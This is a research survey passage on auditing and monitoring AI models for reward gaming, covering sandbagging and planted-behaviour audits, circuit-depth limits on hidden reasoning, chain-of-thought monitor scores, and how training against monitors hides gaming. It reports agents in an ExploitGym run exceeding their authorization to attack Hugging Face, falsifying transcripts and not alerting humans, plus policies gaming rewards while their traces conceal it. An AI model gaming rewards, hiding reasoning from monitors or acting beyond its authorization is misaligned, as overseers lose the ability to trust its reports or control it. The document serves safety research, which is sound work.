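Audits that succeed on models deliberately trained to misbehave may not detect gaming that a policy learned from its reward. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their targets may be unusually easy to audit, because fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples changes a small, readable part of a network. Their results also varied widely with the training method. Averaged over all tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of investigations of the easiest type of model, which was trained on documents and had the milder training against confession, but in only 22.2% for models trained on conversations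 and with KTO. On the latter, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Having the target continue plain text worked best on models trained on documents, probably because they had learned to write such documents. A policy that learns to game its reward through reinforcement learning may never have seen a description of that behavior.

Unlike a planted behaviour, gaming that emerges during reinforcement learning has also been selected for going unnoticed. Wang and colleagues argue that policies and evaluators adapt to each other during training, which can preserve the evaluator's blind spots. If an auditor uses a judge similar to the one that gave the reward, that judge will tend to miss the gaming that survives training.

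Planted behaviour can also be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team trained models to underperform directly, so the models didn't need to work out when or how to do it. A model that had to plan its sandbagging might reveal the plan in its written reasoning, though it might also adapt to the auditor's attempts to expose it.

In the ARA experiments, more than half of the coding answers were gamed, so a trusted judge would have found an example within a few samples. Detecting an unfamiliar kind of gaming was much harder. An Auditor trained to spot agreement with users had an AUC of about 0.75 on excessive length, and one trained on excessive length did about as well on agreement. Transfer to or from coding was weaker, with AUCs of only 0.55 to 0.62. Yet gaming itself did spread from coding to another setting, as a Hacker trained only on coding gave in to mistaken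 users 58.7% of the time, up from 36.2%.

AuditBench provides another example by accident. In about 11% of the KTO training pairs, an error had put users' messages where the model's answers should have been, always in the examples to imitate. The models learned to follow their answers with an invented reply from the user. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in 20% of about 11,000 transcripts when they searched for behaviours they had not planted. They then corrected the data and retrained the models. As in reward gaming, the training signal had favoured something the designers didn't want. The fault was easy to find because it was common and anyone who read a transcript could recognise it. Neither example shows how well auditors would detect learned gaming that is rare or hard to recognise.

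### Does a failed audit mean that the problem is hard?

A successful audit shows that one auditor could solve one instance of the detection problem. When Claude Haiku finds a hidden behaviour within 25,000 tokens, for example, the result doesn't contradict any theorem about the worst case.

A failed audit proves even less, because the auditor may have lacked time, the right tool or luck. Sheshadri and colleagues trained one model to be sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed particular laws. The auditor found this in one of 16 investigations using ordinary chat, and in 15 of 16 using either of two tools that generate many inputs, with the same limit on how much it could write itself. The failures in the sandbagging game have similar explanations. The blue team had good evidence against Cedar but didn't trust it, and ran out of time for the test that would have exposed Oak.

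Researchers usually show that a detection problem is computationally hard by giving a reduction, but a long record of failed attempts to solve it can also be evidence. Cryptographers trust that factoring large numbers is hard largely because many capable people have worked on it for decades without finding an efficient method. Audits of trained models have no comparable record, though Taylor and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues have both released their models, so others can now try to audit them.

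The games also posed a different problem from the one in the backdoor theorems, where a model with an undetectable backdoor behaves well until someone supplies the key. Cedar and Oak sandbagged by default and stopped when given a password (for Oak, a tool description indented by two spaces instead of the usual four). The blue team could therefore see the bad behaviour without the password and had to decide whether it was deliberate, which is closer to judging a single episode than to searching for a trigger.

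The AuditBench model that comes closest to having a trigger gives only positive feedback to users who say they are researchers at Anthropic. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this. But when a tool made the model write messages as if it were the user, it wrote as people who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the auditor then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one version and 14 of 16 of another. The model was reproducing a trigger that had appeared throughout its training conversations. This method can't expose the signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, because the network can't produce signatures. Learned gaming should be closer to the AuditBench case, since it too begins in situations that occurred in training.

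## When must a model's reasoning appear in its written trace?

The audits in the previous section relied mainly on models' answers and activations. An auditor who can also read a model's reasoning trace may find gaming much more easily, but only if the relevant reasoning is in the trace. For transformers, there is a mathematical argument that some of this reasoning must appear there, because the network has no other way to carry out a long computation step by step.

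A transformer generates text one token at a time, choosing each token with one *forward pass* through a fixed number of layers. Each layer works on the results of the layer below, at the current position in the text and at earlier ones. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a generated token, which the next pass reads as part of its input. So if each step of a computation needs the result of the previous step, the number of layers limits how many steps the model can complete without writing down an intermediate result. A longer prompt gives the network more positions to process in parallel, but no more layers.

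### Shallow circuits

The *depth* of a circuit is the number of logic gates on the longest path from an input to an output. This is also the time the circuit would take if every gate worked as soon as its inputs were ready. The class *TC⁰* contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays constant and whose number of gates grows at most polynomially as the input gets longer. Each gate computes "and", "or", "not" or "majority" (which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1) and can read any number of inputs.

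Such *shallow* circuits can sort a list or multiply and divide long numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that these circuits can also compute a forward pass of any fixed transformer whose numerical precision grows only logarithmically with the length of the text. So if shallow circuits can't solve a problem, such a transformer can't solve it in one pass.

For example, suppose five cups stand in a row and each instruction in a list of n rearranges them. Finding the final order of the cups means multiplying n elements of a *group*, here a set of rearrangements that can be combined and undone. The order of the instructions matters. If three cups stand in the order ABC, swapping the first two and then the last two gives BCA, but the same swaps in the opposite order give CAB.

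Following the instructions one at a time takes n steps. A faster method combines neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. This takes seven rounds for 128 instructions, but the number of rounds still grows with n. If order didn't matter, as when someone turns a dial by n amounts, a shallow circuit could add up all the amounts at once.

Most theorists believe that no shallow circuit can solve the cup problem for the group *A₅*, the 60 rearrangements of five cups that an even number of swaps can produce. This claim is equivalent to the unproved conjecture that TC⁰ doesn't contain all of NC¹, the class of problems that logarithmic-depth circuits of two-input gates can solve. If the conjecture is true, a 2013 result by Miles and Viola implies that shallow circuits do essentially no better on random lists than guessing among the 60 rearrangements.

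The problem is hard on average because anyone can disguise a particular list of instructions as a random one. Adding a random rearrangement after each instruction and undoing it at the start of the next makes the combined instructions look random, and changes the final order only in a way that is easy to reverse. If a circuit did noticeably better than guessing on random lists, one could run it on many disguised copies of any list and work out the right result from its answers. Hardness in the worst case therefore implies hardness on average, as it does for the lattice problems behind some planted backdoors.

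### What a model can do without its trace

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, define the *ceiling* of a task as the best accuracy that shallow circuits can reach on it. The ceiling is 100% for the dial and 1 in 60 for A₅. They prove three theorems that hold for every transformer, however it was trained:

- *Necessity.* If an auditor replaces the trace with text that doesn't depend on its content, such as filler or a restatement of the question, accuracy falls to the ceiling or below. The answer then comes from a constant number of forward passes, which a shallow circuit can reproduce.
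- *Depth.* No shallow computation can write traces like those of a model that beats the ceiling. The total variation distance between its traces and the model's must be at least the model's accuracy minus the ceiling. For a model that always solves the A₅ problem, this is about 59/60.
- *Locality.* Once the trace is finished, a shallow circuit could work out the model's answer from the question and the trace, because the model itself needs only one more pass.

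He and colleagues tested these predictions on small transformers. Models that wrote down the result after every instruction were always right on A₅, for lists of up to 128 instructions. When the researchers replaced the trace with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, where guessing gives 1.7%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer did not change this result. Without a trace, a two-layer model could follow about the first 8 instructions of a long list, a four-layer model about 30, and an eight-layer model about 110.

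The researchers also erased the traces of four open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. Without a trace, the models still solved 13% to 33% of these problems. Qwen3-32B, the largest model, lost 82 points on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 69 points on the 2025 edition.

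Shuffling the sentences of a trace changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, probably because the model only had to find the sentence that stated the answer. Shuffling individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the trace did. With only the first half of its trace, Qwen3-32B answered 33% of the 2024 AIME problems correctly, and that half already contained the answer for 38% of them.

These losses don't prove that the mathematics problems require long serial computation, because nobody knows their ceilings. A model without a trace can also fail because training never taught it a shallow method that exists. For example, a shallow circuit can always find the product in another group of 60 elements, but small models trained without a trace were right only a quarter of the time on lists of 128 elements. On problems written in words, Qwen3 models without a trace scored at most 3% on A₅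 and did just as badly on two groups that shallow circuits can handle.

### Measuring hidden depth

The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow. At any fixed input length, a large enough shallow circuit could store every answer in a table, so an auditor of a particular model needs a number for that model rather than an asymptotic result. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes one.

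A system's *opaque serial depth* is defined by treating everything it computes while producing a text as one large circuit and marking the points that people can interpret, such as the tokens. Each marked point is a function of earlier marked points, and a circuit for that function must have some minimum depth. The opaque serial depth is the largest of these minimum depths. The size of these circuits may be at most polynomial in the number of weights, which rules out giant lookup tables. Each gate performs a simple operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, so adding up 1,024 numbers takes ten levels.

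For Google's Gemma 3 1B, a language model with about a billion weights, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a depth of at most 4,370 + 8 log₂ T on a text of T tokens, which comes to 4,490 at the model's maximum text length. For the 27B version, the bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, or 11,662 at most. Doubling the text's length adds only 8 levels to the bound for the 1B model and 20 for the 27B model.

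These figures are upper bounds, since finding the shallowest possible circuit is probably intractable. An auditor needs an upper bound to limit hidden computation, but most of the 4,490 levels are spent adding up long lists of numbers, so they should not be counted as 4,490 steps of reasoning.

In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) get a bound of 1,954 for the same Gemma model. They allow each gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values, which lets them merge several operations into one. Bounds for different models are therefore comparable only if they are calculated the same way.

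Sheffield and colleagues mainly change how to decide which points count as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this partly to judgement. They suggest testing whether someone can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what appears at a point, or considering what training optimised that point to do. Sheffield and colleagues set conditions that a developer can check before training. The model must start out producing material that humans can understand at that point, its possible outputs must not expand beyond that material, and nobody may modify the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data. Training also must not let gradients flow back through the tokens.

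Ordinary reinforcement learning never changes the depth under this definition, even if it turns the trace into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues defined depth this way so that developers can use the measure when deciding what to train. The depth limits how much serial computation can bypass the tokens, but an auditor has to check separately whether anyone can read them.

A large depth can also be harmless. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, repeats a normalisation procedure many times in every layer, which adds about 12,200 levels of depth over 61 layers. Each repetition works on only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so the procedure can't do any dangerous reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge this as a flaw in their measure.

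### Architectures that reason outside the text

The depth of open models has grown slowly, roughly as the fourth root of the number of weights active in each pass. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that the depth of standard transformers will double every three to four years if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year. Changing the architecture can increase depth much faster. A *looped transformer* that repeats all its layers k times before writing each token is about k times as deep. A model that feeds its internal state back into its first layer a thousand times, instead of writing a token each time, has a thousand times the opaque depth of a single pass.

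Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's Astra model uses recurrent depth, a method of this general kind, and that this makes part of the model's reasoning harder to monitor. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports the response of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Reusing layers adds hidden computation before each token, as ordinary extra layers do, but Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that it doesn't by itself suppress the visible trace.

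If Pachocki is right, Astra is far from the architectures that would make a trace unnecessary. But doubling a model's depth can still matter. In the cup experiments, going from four layers to eight more than tripled the number of instructions a model could follow in one pass. Pachocki compares Astra with GPT-4, but Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's more recent models may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors. Sheffield's group reports that Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models. The cause is unclear, but they consider greater depth a plausible contributor.

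The upper bound on a model's opaque serial depth can depend heavily on whether its intermediate states count as interpretable. Google's DiffusionGemma, for example, starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 steps, instead of writing one token after another. Between steps it passes on the current tokens and lists of numbers that people can't read directly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates a bound of 608,016 if these intermediate states are uninterpretable, which is 28.6 times the bound for the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If the states are interpretable, the bound drops to 23,571, or 1.1 times that of Gemma 4.

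To find out which figure was more appropriate, Engels and colleagues restricted the numbers to information about a few likely tokens at each position. Keeping only the eight likeliest tokens, or only those with a probability above 3%, didn't reduce benchmark performance. Most tokens above 3% matched or resembled the final text at that position or nearby. In tests of how much a monitor could learn from the models' output, DiffusionGemma did about as well as Gemma 4. Engels and colleagues warn that this may not hold for later models, especially after a lot of reinforcement learning. Their result also shows that a high opaque depth limits an auditor only while nobody can decode the hidden states.

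### From necessary computation to oversight

Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025 that monitoring is promising because models must write out their reasoning to do hard tasks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues attribute this to the same bottleneck, since a transformer can do long serial reasoning only through its written trace. They add that, under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits can't solve some planning problems, so a network with limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one pass.

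A 2025 experiment by Emmons and colleagues supports this case. They chose tasks that a language model could do well only by using its trace, and looked for prompts that would let it evade a monitor without doing worse at the task. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the models struggled to do both. This evidence is limited to the models and prompts tested, whereas the circuit theorems apply to every transformer but don't involve a monitor.

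The argument is most convincing for misbehaviour that needs a long plan. Sheffield and colleagues give the examples of secretly running a copy of a model inside its developer's systems and of behaving well in training to gain power later. A policy would probably have to develop and revise a strategy to do either, and if it could do little serial reasoning in a single pass, it would have to work out that strategy in the text. Sheffield and colleagues accept that some harmful acts need no such planning.

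Much reward gaming is probably simple enough that a model can do it without writing out its reasoning. For example, the coding agent that has to recognise prime numbers can see the ten test numbers. It only has to notice the tests and write a table of ten answers, which may take less serial computation than writing a correct program. The circuit results give no reason to expect the agent to mention this plan in its trace. Even a longer exploit, such as searching for hidden source code, could consist of many commands that are each easy to choose. The commands would be visible, but the agent would not have to explain them. Neither the ceiling theorems nor the depth measures determine how much serial computation any known kind of reward gaming requires.

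Even when a task is too hard to do without a written trace, the trace may not show a decision to cheat. Suppose an agent needs a long trace to write a large program, and at one point decides to add a special case for the visible tests. The trace must contain the serial computation that writing the program requires. But if the agent can decide to cheat within one forward pass, that decision can stay in the activations while the trace covers only the legitimate work.

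A trace also doesn't have to be readable to carry a computation. In the cup problem, a model could give each of the 60 possible arrangements an arbitrary code word and write down the right one after every instruction. The trace would be just as useful to the model, but meaningless to anyone without the code. He and colleagues state that their theorems don't require traces to be faithful or human-readable. The usual reason to expect readable traces comes from training rather than circuit depth, because models first learn to write by imitating people.

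A readable trace can also be false. An agent could write out every step of a correct calculation and falsely add that it hasn't looked at the test file. He and colleagues prove that text contributes nothing to their bound if a shallow circuit could generate it from the question and the rest of the trace. A stock assurance of honesty is an example. The agent needs the trace to do the calculation its answer depends on, but the answer need not depend on the assurance.

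The depth argument also applies to a monitor that reads a trace and gives its verdict in one forward pass, because such a monitor is itself a shallow circuit. It can check a trace that records the arrangement of the cups after each instruction, because it can check all the steps in parallel. If the trace skips from the first arrangement to the last, the monitor would have to compute the missing steps itself, which it can't do in one pass.

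He and colleagues claim that if a trace contains only a conclusion, any shallow method of checking the conclusion would also be a shallow method of finding it. This is true when there are few possible conclusions. If there are 60 possible arrangements, for example, a circuit can test them all in parallel. It isn't true of satisfiability, where a shallow circuit can check a proposed assignment but probably can't find one that works. A monitor that writes its own reasoning can do more than one that answers immediately, but it uses more computation.

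The necessity theorem suggests a test for gaming that doesn't involve reading the trace. Suppose the honest way to do a task requires more serial computation than the policy can do in one pass. If the policy still scores highly when the auditor replaces its trace with filler, it must be getting the score in some other way, perhaps from a leaked answer. The auditor needs to know the limit on how well the task can be done honestly in one pass. Theory provides that limit for long lists of cup instructions, if the conjecture about TC⁰ is true, but not for writing software. A drop in the score wouldn't show that the policy is honest, because a policy that uses its trace to work out how to cheat would also do worse without it.

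## How well do monitors of reasoning traces catch reward gaming?

A *monitor* is a program, usually another language model, that reads a policy's trace or actions and flags suspected gaming. A transformer can probably carry out many kinds of gaming without writing about them, so experiments are needed to find out how often its trace reveals them. In early work, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that monitors that read a coding agent's trace were far better at catching reward hacking than monitors given only its actions. An edit to a test file can look like ordinary maintenance, but there is little doubt about its purpose if the agent has just written that it wants to get round the tests.

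### What agents wrote during a real attack

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a target program using one specified flaw. An estimated 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken that way. Agents with impossible tasks often tried to fool the automatic scorer instead. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

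Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw traces (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Many agents acknowledged in writing that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Such remarks rarely changed what the agents did. One agent refused to take part, and another avoided the most disruptive actions but continued the attack. A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none did.

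The reasoning traces were in one respect more trustworthy than the record of actions. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so at least a fifth of the agents showed interest in tampering with the transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contain falsified records of actions, and all the falsifications were apparently small tests. The agents discussed the tampering openly in their reasoning traces, and Wijk and colleagues saw no similar interest in altering those traces.

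The investigation shows that incriminating traces exist, but it doesn't measure how reliably a monitor would find them. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the message board, so they include few innocent runs on which a monitor could raise a false alarm. The check on whether agents knew they were doing something unintended covered only 10 to 30 transcripts.

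Reading the traces was also expensive. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, which used about $400,000 in API credits over six days. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made errors that the investigators took some time to notice, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the agents' account was deliberately misleading.

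### Scoring a monitor

To measure how well a monitor works, experimenters need runs that they already know to be gamed or honest. *Sensitivity* is the share of gamed runs that the monitor flags, and *specificity* is the share of honest runs that it passes. A monitor can get perfect sensitivity by flagging every run, or perfect specificity by flagging none, so researchers often multiply the two. The product is called g-mean² because it is the square of their geometric mean. A monitor with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity scores 0.81, and one that flags runs by coin toss scores 0.25.

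In December 2025, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a version of this score in *Monitoring Monitorability*. It suits experiments with an *intervention*, a change that makes a policy more likely to misbehave, such as a misleading hint in the prompt. Some policies would misbehave occasionally without the intervention, and the score doesn't require the monitor to catch that part. It is

min(1, s/r) × √(t₁t₀),

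where s is the monitor's sensitivity on runs with the intervention and r is the share of the gaming in those runs that the intervention caused. The specificities t₁ and t₀ are the shares that the monitor passes among the non-gaming runs with the intervention and among all runs without it. For example, if a policy games on 67% of runs with the intervention and on 15% without it, r is (67 − 15)/67, or about 0.78. A monitor that catches 78% of the gamed runs then gets full marks for sensitivity.

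Hints in the prompt can make the monitor's job too easy. A policy influenced by a hint often mentions it in the trace, so the monitor only has to detect that the same hint appears in both. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, changed the training reward instead of the prompts.

### Gaming that the trace doesn't mention

Yan and Hewitt trained two copies of each of three open models, one on a reward that matched the stated task and the other on a reward that contradicted it. They used three tasks:

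- *Length.* The prompt sets a word limit, but the flawed reward pays only for answers that exceed it.
- *Judging.* The model has to judge fairly between an answer from Google's Gemini and one from Anthropic's Claude that people liked equally. The flawed reward pays most when it gives Gemini a preference of 0.9 out of 1.
- *Coding.* The prompt asks for a program that passes all the tests, but the flawed reward pays only for programs that pass some tests and fail others.

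The monitor received the prompt, a statement of the task's intent and the trace, but not the answer. It had to predict whether the model was pursuing the stated intent. The table gives the range of results across the three models, using the intervention score defined above. The last column shows the effect of a remedy discussed below.

| Task | Gaming after training on the flawed reward | Score with GPT-4.1 mini as monitor | Score with GPT-5.6 Luna as monitor | Score with Luna after the remedy |
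|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 100% | 0.01–0.05 | 0.08–0.31 | 0.17–0.91 |
| Judging | 93–100% | 0.00–0.01 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.25–0.52 |
| Coding | 59–67% | 0.00–0.15 | 0.00–0.27 | 0.15–0.31 |

The stronger monitor, Luna, flagged only 18% of the gamed runs on average. Its mean score was 0.13, compared with 0.04 for the weaker one. A coin flip would score higher, at 0.25, but would be a worse monitor in practice because it would flag half of all honest runs. The monitors' scores are low mainly because they miss gaming, so an alarm from Luna is still informative.

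A stronger monitor helped only when the trace contained evidence of gaming. On the length task, Luna sometimes inferred from a long list of planned topics that the answer would be too long. Some coding traces included a draft of the program, which Luna could check for errors. In other coding runs, the trace had shrunk to phrases such as "Output code", leaving almost nothing to read. The judging traces rarely mentioned any preference for Gemini, so the stronger monitor caught hardly any more gaming than the weaker one.

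In many of these runs, the models reasoned about the task in the prompt, while training shaped their answers to suit the reward. On the length task, a model could plan in its trace to stay within the limit and then give an answer three times too long. Yan and Hewitt did not reward the models for deception or use the monitor in training. The result also didn't depend on the prompt contradicting the reward, since removing the word limit from the prompt changed the average score only from 0.21 to 0.19.

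These scores measure how much the trace adds to detection, and a monitor that also saw the answers would do far better on some tasks, for example by counting words. The flawed rewards are also cruder than most accidental ones, since a real test suite seldom rewards a program for failing. But the judging task resembles a harder case for an auditor, because an answer that prefers Gemini doesn't look wrong in isolation.

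### Information that a monitor cannot use

A monitor can fail because the trace lacks the relevant information, or because the monitor can't extract it. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases. Let X be the prompt, Z the trace and Y the verdict on the output, such as whether it games the reward. The *conditional mutual information* I(Y; Z | X) measures how much reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the verdict for someone who already knows the prompt.

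Anwar and colleagues compare the best possible monitor that sees both the prompt and the trace with the best possible monitor that sees only the prompt. Seeing the trace can raise accuracy by at most √(2 I(Y; Z | X)), where I(Y; Z | X) is the information, in nats, that the trace adds about the verdict once the prompt is known. If the trace adds 0.005 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the gain is at most ten percentage points, even for a monitor with unlimited computing power.

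A trace can be very informative about the output and still reveal nothing about gaming. The information splits into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y).

The first part concerns the verdict, and the second concerns everything else about the output. If the policy needs the trace for its task, the trace must carry information about the output, but all of that information could belong to the second part. For example, a coding agent could write out only its legitimate work.

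Real monitors fall short of the best possible one for two reasons. An *information gap* arises when the monitor can't predict from the trace what the policy will do. An *elicitation error* arises when the monitor would misjudge the policy's output even with access to it. Anwar and colleagues prove that the shortfall in accuracy is at most √(2(G + E)), where G measures the information gap and E measures the elicitation error. Using the policy as its own monitor removes the information gap if it predicts its outputs exactly as it would produce them, but the elicitation error remains. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation errors to be the larger problem for current models.

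One of Yan and Hewitt's experiments shows how large the first error can be. They gave the gaming models' traces to the original models, which had not been trained on the flawed reward, and had the original models write the answers. For the length task, Yan and Hewitt had chosen a word limit that only about a tenth of the original model's answers exceeded on a separate set of prompts. With the gaming models' traces, between 85% and 93% of the original models' answers exceeded it. The traces therefore contained enough to cause the gaming, but the monitor usually failed to predict it.

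The theory doesn't account for how much computation a monitor needs, so even a trace encrypted with a secure cipher could count as fully informative. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that it also leaves out the possibility that a monitor can read the same information more easily in a trace than in the output.

### When training rewards a clean trace

If a monitor catches gaming, a developer may be tempted to train the policy to avoid being flagged. Baker and colleagues tried this by penalising flagged traces. Zhou and Tao (2026) summarise the result in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, saying that the penalty can suppress visible evidence of gaming faster than it suppresses the gaming, so the policy may keep exploiting the reward after it stops writing about doing so.

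Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) ask whether a reward on the trace is aligned with, independent of or in conflict with the reward on the outcome. Suppose a coding agent earns the most reward by writing special cases for the tests. A penalty for discussing special cases then conflicts with the outcome reward, and the agent can satisfy both by keeping the special cases and dropping the discussion. A reward for writing the trace in English would not conflict with the outcome reward. According to Zhou and Tao, Kaufmann and colleagues found that conflicting rewards can preserve unwanted behaviour while suppressing its discussion.

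Anwar and colleagues tested the effect of monitoring pressure in three settings. In the first, a policy wrote short Python programs that had to pass two visible tests, while a third test was hidden. In the second, the policy solved mathematics problems, and the checker accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. In the third, the policy translated mathematical statements into Lean, a formal language, and the reward checked only that the result was valid Lean. The policies had seven billion weights, and the monitor was a language model of the same size that read the prompt and trace.

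In the mathematics and Lean settings, the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply even when it did not affect the reward. The policy often wrote what looked like a genuine solution, with correct intermediate steps, and then gave an answer that exploited the checker. Rewarding the policy for passing the monitor lowered the monitor's accuracy further in all three settings. On the Python problems, this reward reduced gaming for about the first 400 training steps, but then the policy learned to evade the monitor and resumed gaming.

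Accuracy is an awkward measure because it depends on how often the policy games its reward. A monitor that labels every run honest is 90% accurate when 10% of runs are gamed, and 10% accurate when 90% are. Its accuracy would fall as gaming spread, even if the traces didn't change. The examples of misleading traces are more direct evidence that the traces hid the gaming.

The readability of a trace was a poor guide to how well the monitor could catch reward gaming. A language model graded the final policies' traces at least 3.9 out of 4 for legibility in every setting, with or without pressure from the monitor. It also graded *coverage*, which is how completely the trace explains the answer. In the mathematics setting, coverage rose from 2.1 to 3.3 when the policy was rewarded for passing the monitor, but the monitor's accuracy fell.

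### The same reading with and without much gaming

Some monitors measure how much the policy depends on its reasoning trace, rather than what the trace says. TRACE, which Xinpeng Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, cuts the trace short and checks how early in the trace the policy could earn the reward. If a few words of the trace are enough to earn the reward on a problem that should take long reasoning, the policy may have found a shortcut.

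Zhou and Tao used a related measure in training. They cut the trace at five points, had the policy answer immediately four times from each point, and recorded how often these answers matched its final one. A policy that copies an expected result from a visible test can settle on its answer at once, so early agreement suggests gaming. A version that takes less compute cuts the trace only once, a quarter of the way through. A third monitor was an activation probe.

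They trained Llama-3.1-8B on short Python problems with one visible test and two hidden ones. An answer counted as gaming if it passed the visible test and failed a hidden one, which means that some honest mistakes counted too. Each monitor had three training runs, which differed only in their random seeds:

| Monitor in the reward | Gaming at the end of each run | Typical (median) reading at the end |
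|---|---|---|
| None | 98% (one run) | 1 on the five-cut measure |
| Agreement at five cuts | 16%, 94%, 88% | 0 in every run |
| Agreement at one cut | 93%, 13%, 9% | 0 in every run |
| Activation probe | 95%, 97%, 96% | about 0 in every run |

The agreement measures gave a reading of zero at gaming rates from 9% to 94%, and only the hidden tests showed which runs had more gaming. In those runs, the policies had learned to satisfy the measurement while keeping the exploit. The average reading didn't identify them either. With one cut, it was 0.02 in the run with 93% gaming and 0.13 to 0.15 in the runs with little gaming.

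The probe failed for a simpler reason. Zhou and Tao had validated it on activations at the end of the program, but during training it read a later position. Its score there was almost zero from the first recorded step, so it put hardly any pressure on the policy.

All three monitors had been tested beforehand on 256 answers from an earlier training run, half of them gamed, and had passed with AUCs of 0.73 to 0.78. A language model that read the problem, the visible test, the trace and the program scored 0.505, about the same as guessing, so Zhou and Tao didn't use it in training. Three runs per monitor are too few to establish how often each outcome occurs, but they do show that identical settings can lead to either.

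Advance tests can also mislead if their examples differ from the gaming that arises in training. Researchers often collect gamed answers by prompting a model to cheat, because this is quicker than waiting for training to produce them. According to Zhou and Tao, Lichen Li and colleagues (2026) found that monitors trained on such examples may miss the gaming that reinforcement learning produces.

### Training traces to reveal more

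Yan and Hewitt, as well as Anwar and colleagues, also tried to make traces more informative. Yan and Hewitt first train a model as usual, then show a language model sample answers from that run with their rewards and have it propose eight descriptions of what the reward favours. They keep the description that most improves the original model's reward when added to its prompt. They then start a second run from the original model. Half of the sampled answers come from prompts that contain the description, but the model is trained to produce them from prompts without it, so it learns to mention the reward in its trace unprompted.

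After this training, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 85% of gamed runs on average, up from 18%, and its mean intervention score rose from 0.13 to 0.37. The models still gamed the reward in 79% of runs, down from 87%. False alarms also increased. On the judging task, the monitor flagged correctly trained models because their traces repeated the point that the reward favoured a tie regardless of quality.

The remedy needs a second training run, but an auditor may find the first stage useful on its own. One of the descriptions was "The reward function favors the response authored by Gemini, regardless of response quality," which is enough to identify what is wrong with the reward.

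Anwar and colleagues add a reward for traces that are informative about the output. The reward depends on how probable the output is after its own trace, compared with its average probability after 16 traces for the same prompt. Calculating it requires no examples of gaming. Even when the monitor was part of the reward, its accuracy stayed high in the Python and mathematics settings. Gaming disappeared in the Python setting and never developed in the mathematics setting. In the Lean setting, the policy gamed its reward less but didn't stop.

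The new reward is also a proxy that a policy could exploit, for example by copying its answer into the trace. To test this, Anwar and colleagues trained a larger model on science questions, with instructions that explained what the reward measured. A language model classified about 1% of the traces as deliberately exploiting the measure. But the share of traces that stated the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55% with one version of the instructions and to 26% with another.

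### Astra

OpenAI relies on trace monitoring for some of its most capable models. Its September 2026 evaluations of GPT-6 Astra found "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to the model card quoted in The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*. The card also reports that when the monitor has the full context, Astra scores significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

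OpenAI ran some tests without influencing what the monitor saw and others in which it encouraged the model to evade monitoring. It concludes that models of Astra's class could evade its trace monitors under adversarial conditions, based largely on tests in which it instructed the model to do so. It also reports that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, though the violations Astra does commit could still be harder to catch.

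Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra's own traces than about the precedent, since other companies might adopt similar architectures and take them further. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and it infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which could still include simple reward gaming.

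## What does a clean reasoning trace prove?

If a coding agent writes "Let's hack" and then edits the test file, its reasoning trace is strong evidence that it gamed its reward in that episode. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) quotes this phrase to show how openly models stated such plans. An agent can also think of a way to cheat and then do the task honestly, but an auditor can usually tell whether it cheated by checking what it did next.

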